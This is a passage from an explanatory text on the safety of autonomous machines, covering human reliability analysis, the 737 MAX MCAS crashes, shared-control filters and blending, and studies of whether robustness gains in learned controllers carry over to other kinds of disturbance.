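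Testers can also reproduce the effect of a surprise instead of its cause. A mattress, a stone and a splash of mud can all disable the front camera, so a car that can stop safely without that camera can handle all three, along with causes nobody has anticipated. This method works when a surprise disables a part, but it would not have covered the Cruise crash, where the surprise was a person's position.

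Surprise drills test the people as well as the machine. Some internet companies deliberately cause small failures in their live systems, even at busy times, and Woods reports that they learn from this which skills and tools they need for the next fault. A robotaxi company could run similar drills without telling its remote staff what will fail or when, using a closed track because a drill on public roads would put people at risk.

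The most direct evidence comes from systems in service, where the surprises are real. Operators can record the time to detect, the time to recover and the residual deficit for every incident, and track whether these measures improve. The record covers only surprises that have occurred and been noticed. Any number of uneventful pull-overs would have counted in favour of Cruise's fallback without showing how it would behave with a person under the car.

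## Reliability when operators make mistakes

A machine can meet all three definitions above in tests with a competent operator and still injure people when a real operator makes a mistake. Engineers who define safety as reliability under human error call that machine unsafe, because operators make mistakes often enough to plan for. Suppose 10,000 cars like the bridge commuter's each signal the driver to take over twice a day, and drivers mishandle one takeover in a thousand. The manufacturer can't predict which drivers will fail, but it can expect about 20 failures a day. Those failures are a property of the car, just as its braking distance is, if the car is safe only when the driver makes no mistakes.

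In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich lists operator errors and breakdowns in human teams alongside sensor failures as problems that a robust AI system must withstand.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), classified unsafe acts by what goes wrong in the person's head:

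- A *slip* is a good plan carried out badly. The driver means to brake and presses the accelerator.
- A *lapse* is a failure of memory. The driver forgets that the steering assistance is off.
- A *mistake* is a bad plan carried out well. The driver believes that the car stops for red lights by itself, and lets it drive on.
- A *violation* is a deliberate breach of the rules. The driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands.

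Slips and mistakes need different remedies. Training can correct a mistaken belief about red lights, but experts still make slips, often because they perform a practised action automatically. A machine can sometimes detect a slip from the command alone, since full throttle towards a wall makes little sense under any plan. A mistake is harder to detect because the operator's commands are smooth and purposeful.

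Violations raise the question of who is responsible. Under the ISO/IEC guide's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, a supplier that could have predicted the weight on the steering wheel has to design for it. In 2016 a Tesla driver died when the car, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that drivers could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it, and recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to restrict such systems to their intended conditions. A car can prevent this misuse by checking its map before engaging the system, whereas a warning in the manual works only if the driver follows it.

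### Estimating how often people err

*Human reliability analysis* assigns probabilities to operator errors. Nuclear engineers developed much of it, because a reactor's risk assessment needs a figure for "the operator fails to open the valve" as well as for "the pump fails to start". In THERP, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published for the US nuclear regulator in 1983, the analyst breaks a task into steps and looks up an error probability for each. HEART, which J. C. Williams introduced in 1986, starts from broad types of task instead. Some of its standard values are:

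| Type of task | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Complex, needing much understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, practised and quick | 0.02 |
| Completely familiar, well designed, with time to correct errors | 0.0004 |

The analyst then adjusts the value for bad working conditions:

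$$P = P_0 \prod_i \big(1 + a_i (F_i - 1)\big)$$

Here $F_i$ is the most that condition $i$ can multiply the error rate, and $a_i$ is the share of that effect the analyst thinks applies. The maximum factor is 11 for shortage of time and 17 for unfamiliarity. Suppose an analyst treats the takeover on the bridge as a routine task, with 40 per cent of the time effect and 10 per cent of the unfamiliarity effect. The estimated error probability is $0.02 \times 5 \times 2.6 = 0.26$, which means about one driver in four would make an error.

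Much of that answer depends on the analyst's judgement: it falls to 0.16 if the analyst counts 20 per cent of the time effect instead of 40. Researchers compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews in a reactor simulator at Halden, Norway, and found large differences between methods. Later work also found large differences between analysts using the same method.

Errors also tend to occur together, because an operator who forgets one valve is probably distracted or on the wrong page of the procedure. If the chance of forgetting each of two valves is 0.003 and the errors are independent, the operator forgets both about 9 times in a million. Under THERP's rule for high dependence, an operator who forgets the first has about a one-half chance of forgetting the second, so the operator forgets both about 1,500 times in a million.

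The tables are weakest on harmful actions that are not part of any procedure. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they believed the reactor had too much. An analyst working from a list of required steps could easily have missed that possibility. The figures also come largely from industrial work by trained staff, who may have minutes to respond. In THERP's standard curve, the chance that a control-room crew has not diagnosed an abnormal event is one in ten after 10 minutes and one in a thousand after 30 minutes. Failure is treated as certain for the first minute, and a driver on a bridge has only seconds. Estimates like these can show which errors a design must expect every day, but they are too rough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

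### When the goal itself is wrong

An operator can also err by asking for the wrong thing. Dietterich calls a badly stated goal "a particularly serious form of human error". A wrong goal affects everything the machine does afterwards, whereas a wrong steering command does damage only until somebody corrects it. A more capable machine will also pursue a wrong goal more effectively. The reward that an engineer writes for reinforcement learning is a goal too, so this error can occur before anyone uses the machine.

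Safety limits protect against some bad goals. If a car has firm limits on its speed and its distance from pedestrians, it can obey the order in Dietterich's airport example literally without running anyone over. But suppose a passenger is having a heart attack and names the wrong hospital. The car can drive there perfectly and stay within every limit, yet the passenger may die on the way. To prevent this, the car would have to detect that the destination has no emergency department and ask about it. The delay from asking is minor in a taxi, but may be too long when the operator has two seconds to act.

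### Pilots in the 737 MAX safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers assume that operators will respond promptly and correctly. Engineers wrote its control software by hand, without machine learning. One function, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

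Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. On that assumption, Boeing did not classify the fault as catastrophic, and a design that relied on one sensor was acceptable. A US congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. MCAS moved the horizontal tail by 0.27 degrees a second, so the tail would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. Within ten seconds, it would move the full 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command in a single activation.

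The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had included the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor failure that caused it, so they left out much of what the pilots would face. On the real flights, the false readings also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots' manual didn't mention MCAS.

Three crews are known to have encountered the fault. The first, flying the Lion Air plane the evening before it crashed, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The next day's captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched the motor off, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. Three crews are too few to estimate an error rate, but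 their flights show that a correct response was possible and that nobody should have relied on it.

### Blending and filtering a command

In *shared control*, a person and a machine both determine the action taken, so the machine can compensate for some errors. One way is *blending*, which averages the two commands:

$$u = \alpha\, u_{\text{human}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{machine}}$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the operator's share. Alternatively, in *filtering*, the safety filter from the robustness section checks the operator's commands instead of a learned policy's.

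In the one-number machine, disturbances are at most 0.2 and the safe set is $|x| \le 4$. The operator pushes the joystick to $+0.5$, which increases a positive drift. The machine's own command always steers toward the centre, and the blend weights the two commands equally.

| Drift now | Operator | Machine | Blended command | Drift after blending | Filtered command | Drift after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
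| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 3.9 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 4.23 to 4.63 | −0.88 | 3.6 to 4 |

Blending halves the operator's command at the centre, even though the command is harmless there. Near the edge, where the command is dangerous, blending corrects it too little and the machine leaves the safe set. To guarantee that the machine stays inside from 3.9, the blend could give the operator a weight of at most 8 per cent. The filter leaves the command at the centre unchanged and changes the one near the edge just enough to keep the machine inside. However, the filter needs a safe set and a bound on the disturbances, while a blend can run without either.

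Designers can improve blending by varying the weight on the user's commands with the danger. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, describe a wheelchair that has to cross a room without hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner. Where a collision is likely, the user's weight might fall to 0.1. The method blends the probabilities of choosing each move instead of the moves themselves, because a robot cannot carry out an average of "up" and "right" (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019, *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*). At that weight, a dangerous choice by the user still goes through one time in ten, so the designers calculate the machine's choices to keep the overall probability of a crash below a stated limit.

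That calculation requires a model of the user, which the researchers learn from people steering in a simulation, and the guarantee covers only users who behave like the model. In a small example extended from one of theirs, a robot makes two choices in a row, each between a riskier and a safer option. It ends in a bad state 36 per cent of the time if it always takes the riskier option, 25 per cent if it picks at random and 16 per cent if it always takes the safer one. The limit is 21 per cent. If the designers expect a user who picks at random, they can give that user a weight of 58 per cent and stay just within the limit. But if the user always prefers the riskier option, the robot ends in the bad state 27 per cent of the time with the same weight.

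### Inferring what the operator wants

If a robot knows the goal, it can ignore a stray command and help with the rest. He, Ghasemi and colleagues (2021), in *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy*, infer the goal from the way a person pushes a robot arm. They assume that people tend to push towards what they want:

$$P(\text{push } w \mid \text{goal } a) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \langle w,\; x_a - x\rangle\big)$$

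The bracketed term is large when the push $w$ points from the arm's position $x$ towards the goal's position $x_a$. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person aims.

Suppose two cups stand half a metre away, at right angles to each other, and $\beta = 2$. The robot starts by giving each cup a 50 per cent probability of being the person's goal. A push of one newton towards the left cup raises that cup's probability to 73 per cent, and a second push raises it to 88. If the person's hand then slips towards the right cup, the probability falls back to 73 per cent, and the robot still goes left. Inference can therefore help the robot tolerate a slip, but it doesn't help a person who has chosen the wrong cup, because every well-aimed push makes the robot more certain of the wrong goal.

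A robot that corrects its operator's mistakes can treat a correct command as an error. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a person steering a wheelchair-mounted arm towards a fridge that is not on the robot's list of goals. The robot treats the movement as a mistake and guides the arm back to a task it knows, however often the person tries again. The system proposed in the paper learns tasks from repeated use, and gives control back to the person when the current commands don't closely resemble past ones. This lets the person reach the fridge, but a dangerous error can also look unfamiliar, so the arm still needs a separate filter against collisions.

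### Proofs that cover every command

A designer who doesn't trust any model of the user can treat the user as a disturbance. In the second part of their method, He et al. do this by computing controllers that keep a robot arm away from obstacles under any human force up to a stated bound, whatever its direction or purpose. This is a robustness claim in which the uncertainty set includes the operator. They demonstrated it on a simulated arm with two 75-centimetre links, which an operator pushed from a keyboard with a force of one newton, far less than a person would exert by stumbling and grabbing the arm.

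For some machines, no controller can be safe against every command, so the designer has to change which commands the operator can give. *Graph-Based Controller Synthesis for Safety-Constrained, Resilient Systems* (Bucić, Ornik and Topcu, 2018) gives the example of a vehicle that starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid. At each step it can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. The user picks a group of moves, and the controller picks one move from that group. If the groups are "north or east" and "south, west or stay", a user who keeps choosing the first group forces the vehicle off the grid within three steps. If the groups are "east or west" and "north, south or stay", the controller can keep the vehicle on the grid forever, whatever the user picks and whether the user is careless or an attacker. It alternates between east and west when the user picks the first group,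 and stays put when the user picks the second.

### Tests with human operators

Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, asked 20 people to fly a simulated lunar lander with two joysticks. The lander tips over easily, and two of the three courses had obstacles. Each person flew every course ten times with assistance and ten times without, 1,200 flights in all, and half of them started with the assistance on. The program didn't know where the pilot wanted to go. It used three rules:

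1. If the lander is too close to an obstacle, apply the machine's command.
2. Otherwise, if the pilot's command broadly agrees with the machine's, apply the pilot's.
3. If the two conflict, apply no thrust.

People completed 96.0 per cent of flights safely with assistance and 38.5 per cent without. They made real errors while flying an unstable craft, which makes the result more convincing than one based on artificial mistakes. Assistance also slowed successful flights, raising the average time on the open course from 15.5 to 27 seconds. The third rule blocks some harmless commands, so this program restricts people more than a pure safety filter would.

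Pilots who began with assistance also did better once it was turned off, completing 46 per cent of their unassisted flights, compared with 34 per cent for people who had flown unassisted from the start. The overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but there was a clear difference on the hardest course, where the completion rates were 18 per cent and zero. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the pilots who began with assistance had already flown each course ten times.

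How a filter intervenes also matters. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, put 83 people in a car-racing simulator and divided them into three groups. One group drove without a filter. For another, a filter took over completely at the last possible moment. The third had a smoother filter, which chose the command $u$ closest to the driver's that satisfied

$$Q(x,u) \ge \gamma\, V(x), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

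$V(x)$ is the safety margin the car can still preserve from its current state, and $Q(x,u)$ is the margin left after the command $u$. Like the control barrier functions described earlier, this filter starts correcting well before the margin runs out. Both filters used the same learned estimate of safety, and all the drivers were told that they might receive help, in case believing this changed how they drove.

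The smoother filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with no filter, and drivers didn't feel less in control. It was at least as safe as the last-moment filter and left drivers with more control and comfort. Comfort affects safety because people switch off assistance they dislike. Oh and colleagues mention drivers who disable lane-keeping systems that bounce the car between the lane markings. They tested the filter only in ideal weather on the track where it had trained, and it had no formal guarantee.

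### Misjudged meals and insulin

Many people with type 1 diabetes share control of their insulin with a pump. They estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and take a matching dose, while a controller adjusts a slow background supply. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) cites a study in which about 82 per cent of participants overestimated the carbohydrate in common foods, by 40 per cent on average. Overestimating leads people to take too much insulin, which can push blood glucose dangerously low.

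Suppose a person needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and estimates a 60-gram meal at 84 grams. The person takes 8.4 units instead of 6. Because the controller cannot remove insulin, it can offset the extra 2.4 units only by stopping the pump's normal supply. If that supply is one unit an hour, it must stop for nearly two and a half hours.

Emerson and colleagues tested this error on 30 simulated patients, a third of them children. They trained a controller for each patient on about 208 days of simulated records, then inflated the meal estimates by an average of 20 or 40 per cent. Patients with the learned controller did not spend significantly more time with low blood glucose as the overestimates grew. At 40 per cent, they spent 0.6 percentage points less time in the low range, or about nine minutes a day, than patients with a conventional controller. The learned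 controller also kept its advantage when mealtimes became irregular.

Time in the healthy range rose under both controllers as the overestimates grew, because the extra insulin flattened the peaks after meals. Using this measure alone would therefore hide the error and make misjudging meals look beneficial.

The learned controller received information about meals that the conventional one did not, which may explain part of its advantage. The simulation also left out exercise, stress and illness. The researchers didn't test a forgotten dose, which raises glucose instead of lowering it, so the result is limited evidence about lapses.

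### Harm as a function of the error rate

These experiments suggest how to measure reliability under human error. Let $\varepsilon_j$ be the probability that the operator makes an error of type $j$ on a given trip, $p_j$ the probability of harm if that happens, and $p_0$ the probability of harm when the operator does everything right. If errors are rare enough to come one at a time,

$$P(\text{harm}) = \Big(1 - \sum_j \varepsilon_j\Big)\, p_0 + \sum_j \varepsilon_j\, p_j$$

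A test under ideal use measures only $p_0$. Suppose that when the driver makes no mistakes, car A causes harm on one trip in a million and car B on five in a million, but when the driver makes a mistake, A causes harm one time in ten and B one time in a thousand.

| Slips per trip | Harm per million trips, car A | Harm per million trips, car B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 5 |
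| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 6 |

A is safer in tests that assume ideal use, but B is safer for any driver who slips more than about once in 25,000 trips. A manufacturer should therefore publish the whole curve of safety against error rate, with a separate curve for each type of error, because a car that tolerates slips well may not tolerate mistakes.

Testers can measure $p_j$ without waiting for real errors by recording correct commands and then reversing a steering input, delaying a response by three seconds or substituting a wrong destination. They have to measure the rates $\varepsilon_j$ in actual use. AIhub's *Robust human organizations lessons for artificial intelligence research and application* (2019) proposes that AI systems monitor both themselves and the human team for anomalies and near misses. This monitoring would supply some of the data on error rates.

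Tests that inject errors can overstate or understate the harm from real ones. A person who slips often notices and corrects the mistake at once, but a corrupted recording lacks that correction, so the test may overstate the harm. It understates the harm if real errors happen mostly in conditions that are also hard for the machine. Boeing's simulator test had this fault because it reproduced the unwanted movement of the tail without the alarms that made a correct response less likely. Protection against errors may also raise the error rate if drivers who trust the car pay less attention.

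### Overriding an operator who is right

Pilots and other skilled operators object that a machine able to override their errors can also stop them from preventing an accident. The Lion Air 737 MAX crash supports this objection. The captain was moving the tail in the right direction, but the software kept undoing his correction because it relied on a faulty sensor.

A filter can do the same. Suppose the one-number machine's drift is 3.9, but a broken sensor reports −3.9. The operator can see the true drift and correctly commands −1, which would bring it to between 3.48 and 3.88. The filter calculates from the false reading that this command would take the machine out of the safe set on the negative side, and changes it to $+0.88$. In one step, the drift rises to at least 5.36, past the safety limit of 5.

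Whether overriding the operator saves more people than it harms depends partly on how often the operator and the filter are wrong. Suppose that in a million decisions near the safety limit, the operator is wrong 1,000 times and the filter 10 times, never both at once. The filter then corrects a hundred times as many errors as it introduces. But an operator's slip usually lasts only a moment, while a broken sensor stays broken and can cause the filter to block every attempt to recover. Signs of a fault, such as disagreement between two sensors, also make it more likely that the filter is wrong.

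Boeing's redesigned MCAS, which the US aviation regulator approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the plane nears a stall, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Designers of learned filters could adopt all three measures. They could also provide an override that takes two separate actions, so that a slip seldom triggers it, though a driver with a mistaken belief could still use it.

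Better sensors only partly answer the objection, because the engineers may have defined the safe set wrongly. Suppose a lorry in the wrong lane is heading for the commuter's car, and the only escape is over the kerb onto the empty footpath. If the engineers defined the safe set as the road, a filter with perfect sensors will steer the car back into the lorry's path. The driver needs a way to overrule the filter, and the company needs a record of each override, because some will show that the safe set was wrong.

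## Do gains in one kind of safety carry over to the others?

If a gain under one definition of safety usually improved the others, engineers could train a robot against hard disturbances and expect it to also recover better from surprises and cope better with careless operators. Otherwise, they have to build and test a controller separately for each of the four definitions, which takes a lot of time and money.

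Researchers disagree about this. In his presidential address, Dietterich discussed a theorem that links tail risk to robustness and concluded: "Acting conservatively confers robustness!" Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, found that training a robot arm against one kind of disturbance can also help against others. But Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that neither robustness nor resilience generalises from one kind of disturbance to another. (Simin Li worked on both papers.)

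Whether gains carry over depends on why controllers fail. If they fail mainly because they are badly trained or run with too little margin, one remedy should improve every kind of safety, but if each disturbance exposes a separate weakness, each needs its own remedy.

### A large study of learned teams

Li and colleagues studied teams of learned controllers, called agents, that share one reward. They used four simulated environments built from real robots or real data: pairs of robotic hands, swarms of quadrotors, road traffic, and voltage control in a power grid. Together these contained 18 tasks.

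They defined robustness and resilience by separate formulas. In the notation used so far, with $w$ for the disturbance and $\rho$ for the distribution of starting states, these are

$$J_{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim \rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,w}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\right]$$

$$J_{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_w \sim \rho_w}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=k_w}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\right]$$

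In the robustness formula, the team starts from an ordinary state $x_0$ and the disturbance acts throughout. In the resilience formula, the disturbance pushes the team into a state $x_w$ by step $k_w$ and then stops, so the score depends on what the team does from there.

Both formulas average over disturbances instead of requiring success under every one. They also add up reward, which measures how well the team does its job and only indirectly whether anyone would be hurt. Their resilience test returns the team to normal conditions with all its equipment working, which is easier than operating with a broken camera.

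Two examples with quadrotors show that a controller can do well on one score and poorly on the other. In one task, each of two quadrotors had to fly to its own goal. They did this well in normal conditions and after a disturbance had ended, but drifted off target while small errors corrupted their observations. In another task, the quadrotors reached a shared goal despite extra and larger obstacles, with minor collisions. But when they started from an unfamiliar state close to the goal, they accelerated too fast, overshot and could not settle.

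The study covered 13 types of disturbance. Six corrupted the agents' observations, using random noise, an attack that picks a damaging error at each step, or an attacker trained to do the most damage over time. Each of these three was applied either weakly to all agents or strongly to one. Six more did the same to the agents' actions. The last type changed the surroundings, such as the density of obstacles or the demand for electricity.

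The researchers changed one training setting at a time, which gave 34 configurations, and trained each on 18 tasks with five random seeds. They then evaluated every team 27 times: once undisturbed, once during each of the 13 disturbances and once after each. That makes

$$34 \times 18 \times 5 \times 27 = 82{,}620$$

experiments, on 3,060 trained teams.

Teams that did better in normal conditions also tended to be more robust and more resilient under mild disturbances. This link weakened as disturbances grew more severe (the correlation between severity and weakening was 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience). Robustness and resilience were also only weakly related to each other under severe disturbances. For a power grid, this would mean that good everyday performance is some evidence of how it handles sensor noise but very little of how it handles an earthquake.

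Results also carried over poorly between types of disturbance. A team's score under one kind of observation error predicted its score under other observation errors better than it predicted its score under action errors or changed surroundings. Scores under weak disturbances to the whole team did not predict scores under a strong disturbance to one agent well. The MADDPG algorithm, which adds noise to its own actions throughout training, coped better with action disturbances, while the other two, MAPPO and HAPPO, coped better with observation errors.

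Li and colleagues' statistical tests establish only that correlations between different kinds of disturbance are lower than correlations within a kind, although they call the kinds "uncorrelated". They also trained most of these teams without any disturbances. The study therefore mainly shows which strengths tend to occur together. It doesn't directly show how training a team against action noise affects its observation robustness. On that question, the researchers cite an earlier method whose agents learned to withstand action disturbances but remained vulnerable to observation errors.

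One result supports the view that gains can carry over. Choosing the best training settings for each task, without changing the algorithm, raised normal performance by 52.60 per cent, robustness by 34.78 per cent and resilience by 60.34 per cent on average. In half of the 18 tasks, a single setting mattered more than the choice of algorithm. For example, letting the critic learn faster than the policy generally helped, as did saving the best version of a team instead of the last one. Some standard practices, such as making all agents share one network, often reduced all three scores.

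These percentages are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same three scores they reported. Still, the settings also improved ERNIE, a method designed for robustness, on all three scores. Basic flaws in training seem to damage every kind of safety, and fixing them improves every kind. Once a team is well trained, further gains in one kind may carry over less to the others.

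### Evidence from single robots

A team can fail because its members coordinate badly, so Li and colleagues' results might not apply to a robot working alone. The best single-robot evidence comes from *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's movements.

Guo and colleagues tested such models on simulated household tasks under 17 disturbances to actions, observations, surroundings and instructions. BYOVLA, a method that edits distracting details out of camera images, raised the success rate under visual disturbances by an average of 4.0 percentage points but had no measurable effect under the other disturbances.

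They also trained versions of one model, π0, against different kinds of disturbance. Averaging their results over the six observation disturbances and the five action disturbances gives these success rates:

| Extra training against | Success under observation disturbances | Success under action disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.6% | 44.5% |
| Action noise only | 62.0% | 52.8% |
| Disturbed inputs only | 87.0% | 48.5% |
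| Both | 90.0% | 53.3% |

Training against disturbed inputs raised success under action disturbances by 4.0 points, about half as much as training against action noise did. Most of that gain came from a single disturbance, a constant bias in the arm's movements. Training against action noise produced no overall gain under observation disturbances, because improvements on some were roughly cancelled out by losses on others. It raised success with dead camera pixels from 20.8 to 40.8 per cent, but reduced success with a shifted image from 74.6 to 63.2 per cent. Guo and colleagues cite the dead-pixel result as evidence that robustness carries over, but it did not carry over to observation disturbances as a whole.

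Training a model to handle some disturbances may not help it handle others of the same kind. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models on corrupted instructions and images, and kept some types of corruption back for testing. The success rate of one model, OpenVLA, rose from 44.85 to 55.80 per cent under unfamiliar corruptions of the instructions, but only from 68.56 to 68.63 per cent under unfamiliar corruptions of the images.

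A related test compares robustness with something close to resilience. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran ten models either with noisy camera images or with the arm starting in an unfamiliar pose. The unfamiliar pose resembles Li and colleagues' resilience test because the robot has to recover from an unexpected state. π0 succeeded in 79.4 per cent of tasks with noisy images and 6.6 per cent from unfamiliar poses, while UniVLA succeeded in 25.3 per cent and 50.3 per cent respectively. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.1. A model's score on one test was therefore a poor guide to its score on the other, though ten models, several of them variants of one another, are too few to rule out a moderate link.

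Fei and colleagues also found that a model can score well on robustness because it ignores its instructions, not because it understands them. Rewording the instructions made little difference to one model, OpenVLA-OFT, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

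There is older evidence that gains do carry over. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) reports that simulated robots trained against disturbances to their actions also coped with a change in their own mass, and even performed better with no disturbance. The paper's explanation is that extra weight acts on a robot much as an opponent pushing against its movements would. If so, training carries over when two disturbances affect the machine in the same way, even if their causes differ.

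Training meant to improve robustness does not always produce a gain that could carry over. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) found that two algorithms that train against an adversary did no better overall than two ordinary ones at balancing a pole on a cart. They also tried adding random noise during training, but policies trained without noise were almost always the best, even in noisy tests.

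Training against several kinds of disturbance seems to be the safest response. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes agents that were trained against a single kind and remained vulnerable to mixed disturbances. Agents trained against a balance of observation and action disturbances withstood each kind alone and both together. Similarly, training against both kinds gave the best result in each column of Guo and colleagues' table.

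### One car, four scores

A braking car shows why some improvements help on every measure and others on only one. Suppose the car detects an obstacle 60 metres ahead, takes 0.5 seconds to react, and then brakes at a constant rate. It slows by 6 m/s every second on a dry road, 4 m/s on a wet road and 2 m/s on ice. The road is dry 90 per cent of the time, wet 9 per cent and icy 1 per cent.

If the car travels at speed $v$, reacts after $t$ seconds and brakes at rate $a$, its impact speed is

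$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{\max\big(0,\; v^2 - 2a(60 - vt)\big)}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the car covers 10 metres before it brakes, which leaves 50. On a wet road it needs exactly 50 metres to stop. On ice it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{400 - 200} = 14.1$ m/s. Ice accounts for 1 per cent of cases, so the mean impact speed is 0.14 m/s. The worst tenth of cases are the icy 1 per cent and the wet 9 per cent, so the CVaR is $0.1 \times 14.1 = 1.41$ m/s.

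Two obvious changes could improve this car. It could always drive at 15 m/s, or it could drive at 20 m/s and slow to 14 m/s when it detects ice. To test resilience, suppose the engineers never considered spills, and diesel on the road reduces braking deceleration to 1 m/s². To test reliability under human error, suppose a driver operates the brakes and presses the pedal one second late.

| | Always 20 m/s | Always 15 m/s | 20 m/s, but 14 on ice |
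|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on dry and wet roads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact speed on ice (m/s) | 14.1 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Mean impact speed (m/s) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst tenth (m/s) | 1.41 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Impact speed on the diesel spill (m/s) | 17.3 | 11.0 | 17.3 |
| Impact speed if braking 1 s late on a dry road (m/s) | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Chance of a crash if braking 1 s late | 100% | 1% | 100% |
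| Time to drive 100 km | 83 min 20 s | 111 min 7 s | 83 min 41 s |

All three cars are equally robust if the uncertainty set contains only dry and wet roads, but only the car with the ice detector passes if the set includes ice. The slower car narrowly fails on ice, since it would stop in time at 14.5 m/s.

Driving at 15 m/s improves every other score, because the lower speed gives the car more distance to spare whatever goes wrong, but it adds nearly 28 minutes to a 100-kilometre trip. The ice detector improves scores on ice and adds 21 seconds on average, if 1 per cent of the distance is icy. It doesn't help when the driver reacts late or when the car is on spilled diesel. If it detected wheel slip instead of temperature, it might also react to the diesel. A car that had slowed to 14 m/s before the obstacle appeared would hit it at 9.5 m/s instead of 17.3.

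The ice detector's scores also depend on it never failing and giving enough warning. Slowing from 20 to 14 m/s on ice takes three seconds and 51 metres, so the car has to detect the ice well before the obstacle comes into view. If the detector misses 20 per cent of icy stretches, the CVaR rises from zero to 0.28 m/s. If it misses more than about 27 per cent, the car that always drives at 15 m/s has the lower CVaR.

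Extra margin therefore improves safety under all four definitions, unlike a remedy for one cause. A similar difference may explain part of the disagreement between researchers. Better training settings act like extra margin because they improve the whole policy, while training against noisy images is more like the ice detector, which addresses one cause.

### When limiting tail risk is a form of robustness

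In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved the theorem behind Dietterich's remark, which is that minimising CVaR is the same problem as minimising the average cost against an adversary who can change the probabilities of events within a budget.

At each step $k$, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor $\delta_k$:

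$$\tilde{P}(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k) = P(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k)\; \delta_k(x_{k+1})$$

The new probabilities must still add up to one, and the product of the factors along any possible course of events can be at most $B$, the adversary's budget. Then

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{P}}[C] = \mathrm{CVaR}_{1/B}(C)$$

The worst tenth of outcomes corresponds to a budget of 10. For the car at 20 m/s, the adversary raises the probability of ice tenfold, from 1 to 10 per cent. The average impact speed is then $0.1 \times 14.1 = 1.41$ m/s, which equals the CVaR in the table.

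The adversary's budget covers the whole sequence of events. Suppose a road ices over when there is frost and nobody has salted it. Frost has a 10 per cent chance, and if there is frost, there is a 10 per cent chance that the road is unsalted. The adversary can make frost certain, or make an unsalted road certain once there is frost. Either change uses a factor of 10 and raises the chance of ice from 1 to 10 per cent. The adversary cannot do both, because the product would be 100. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) expresses the same limit by stating that no history can become more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely, where $\alpha$ is the tail fraction.

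Limiting tail risk therefore also provides a kind of robustness. An engineer who keeps the CVaR within a limit also keeps the average cost within that limit for every error in the probabilities that fits the budget. If winters turn out to be ten times as icy as those on record, the car's average impact speed will still be no more than 1.41 m/s. The result can also cover human error if the engineer includes it in the model. If the driver brakes a second late in 1 per cent of cases, whatever the road, the CVaR of the 20 m/s car rises to 2.10 m/s. The average impact speed will then be no more than 2.10 m/s even if late braking becomes ten times as common.

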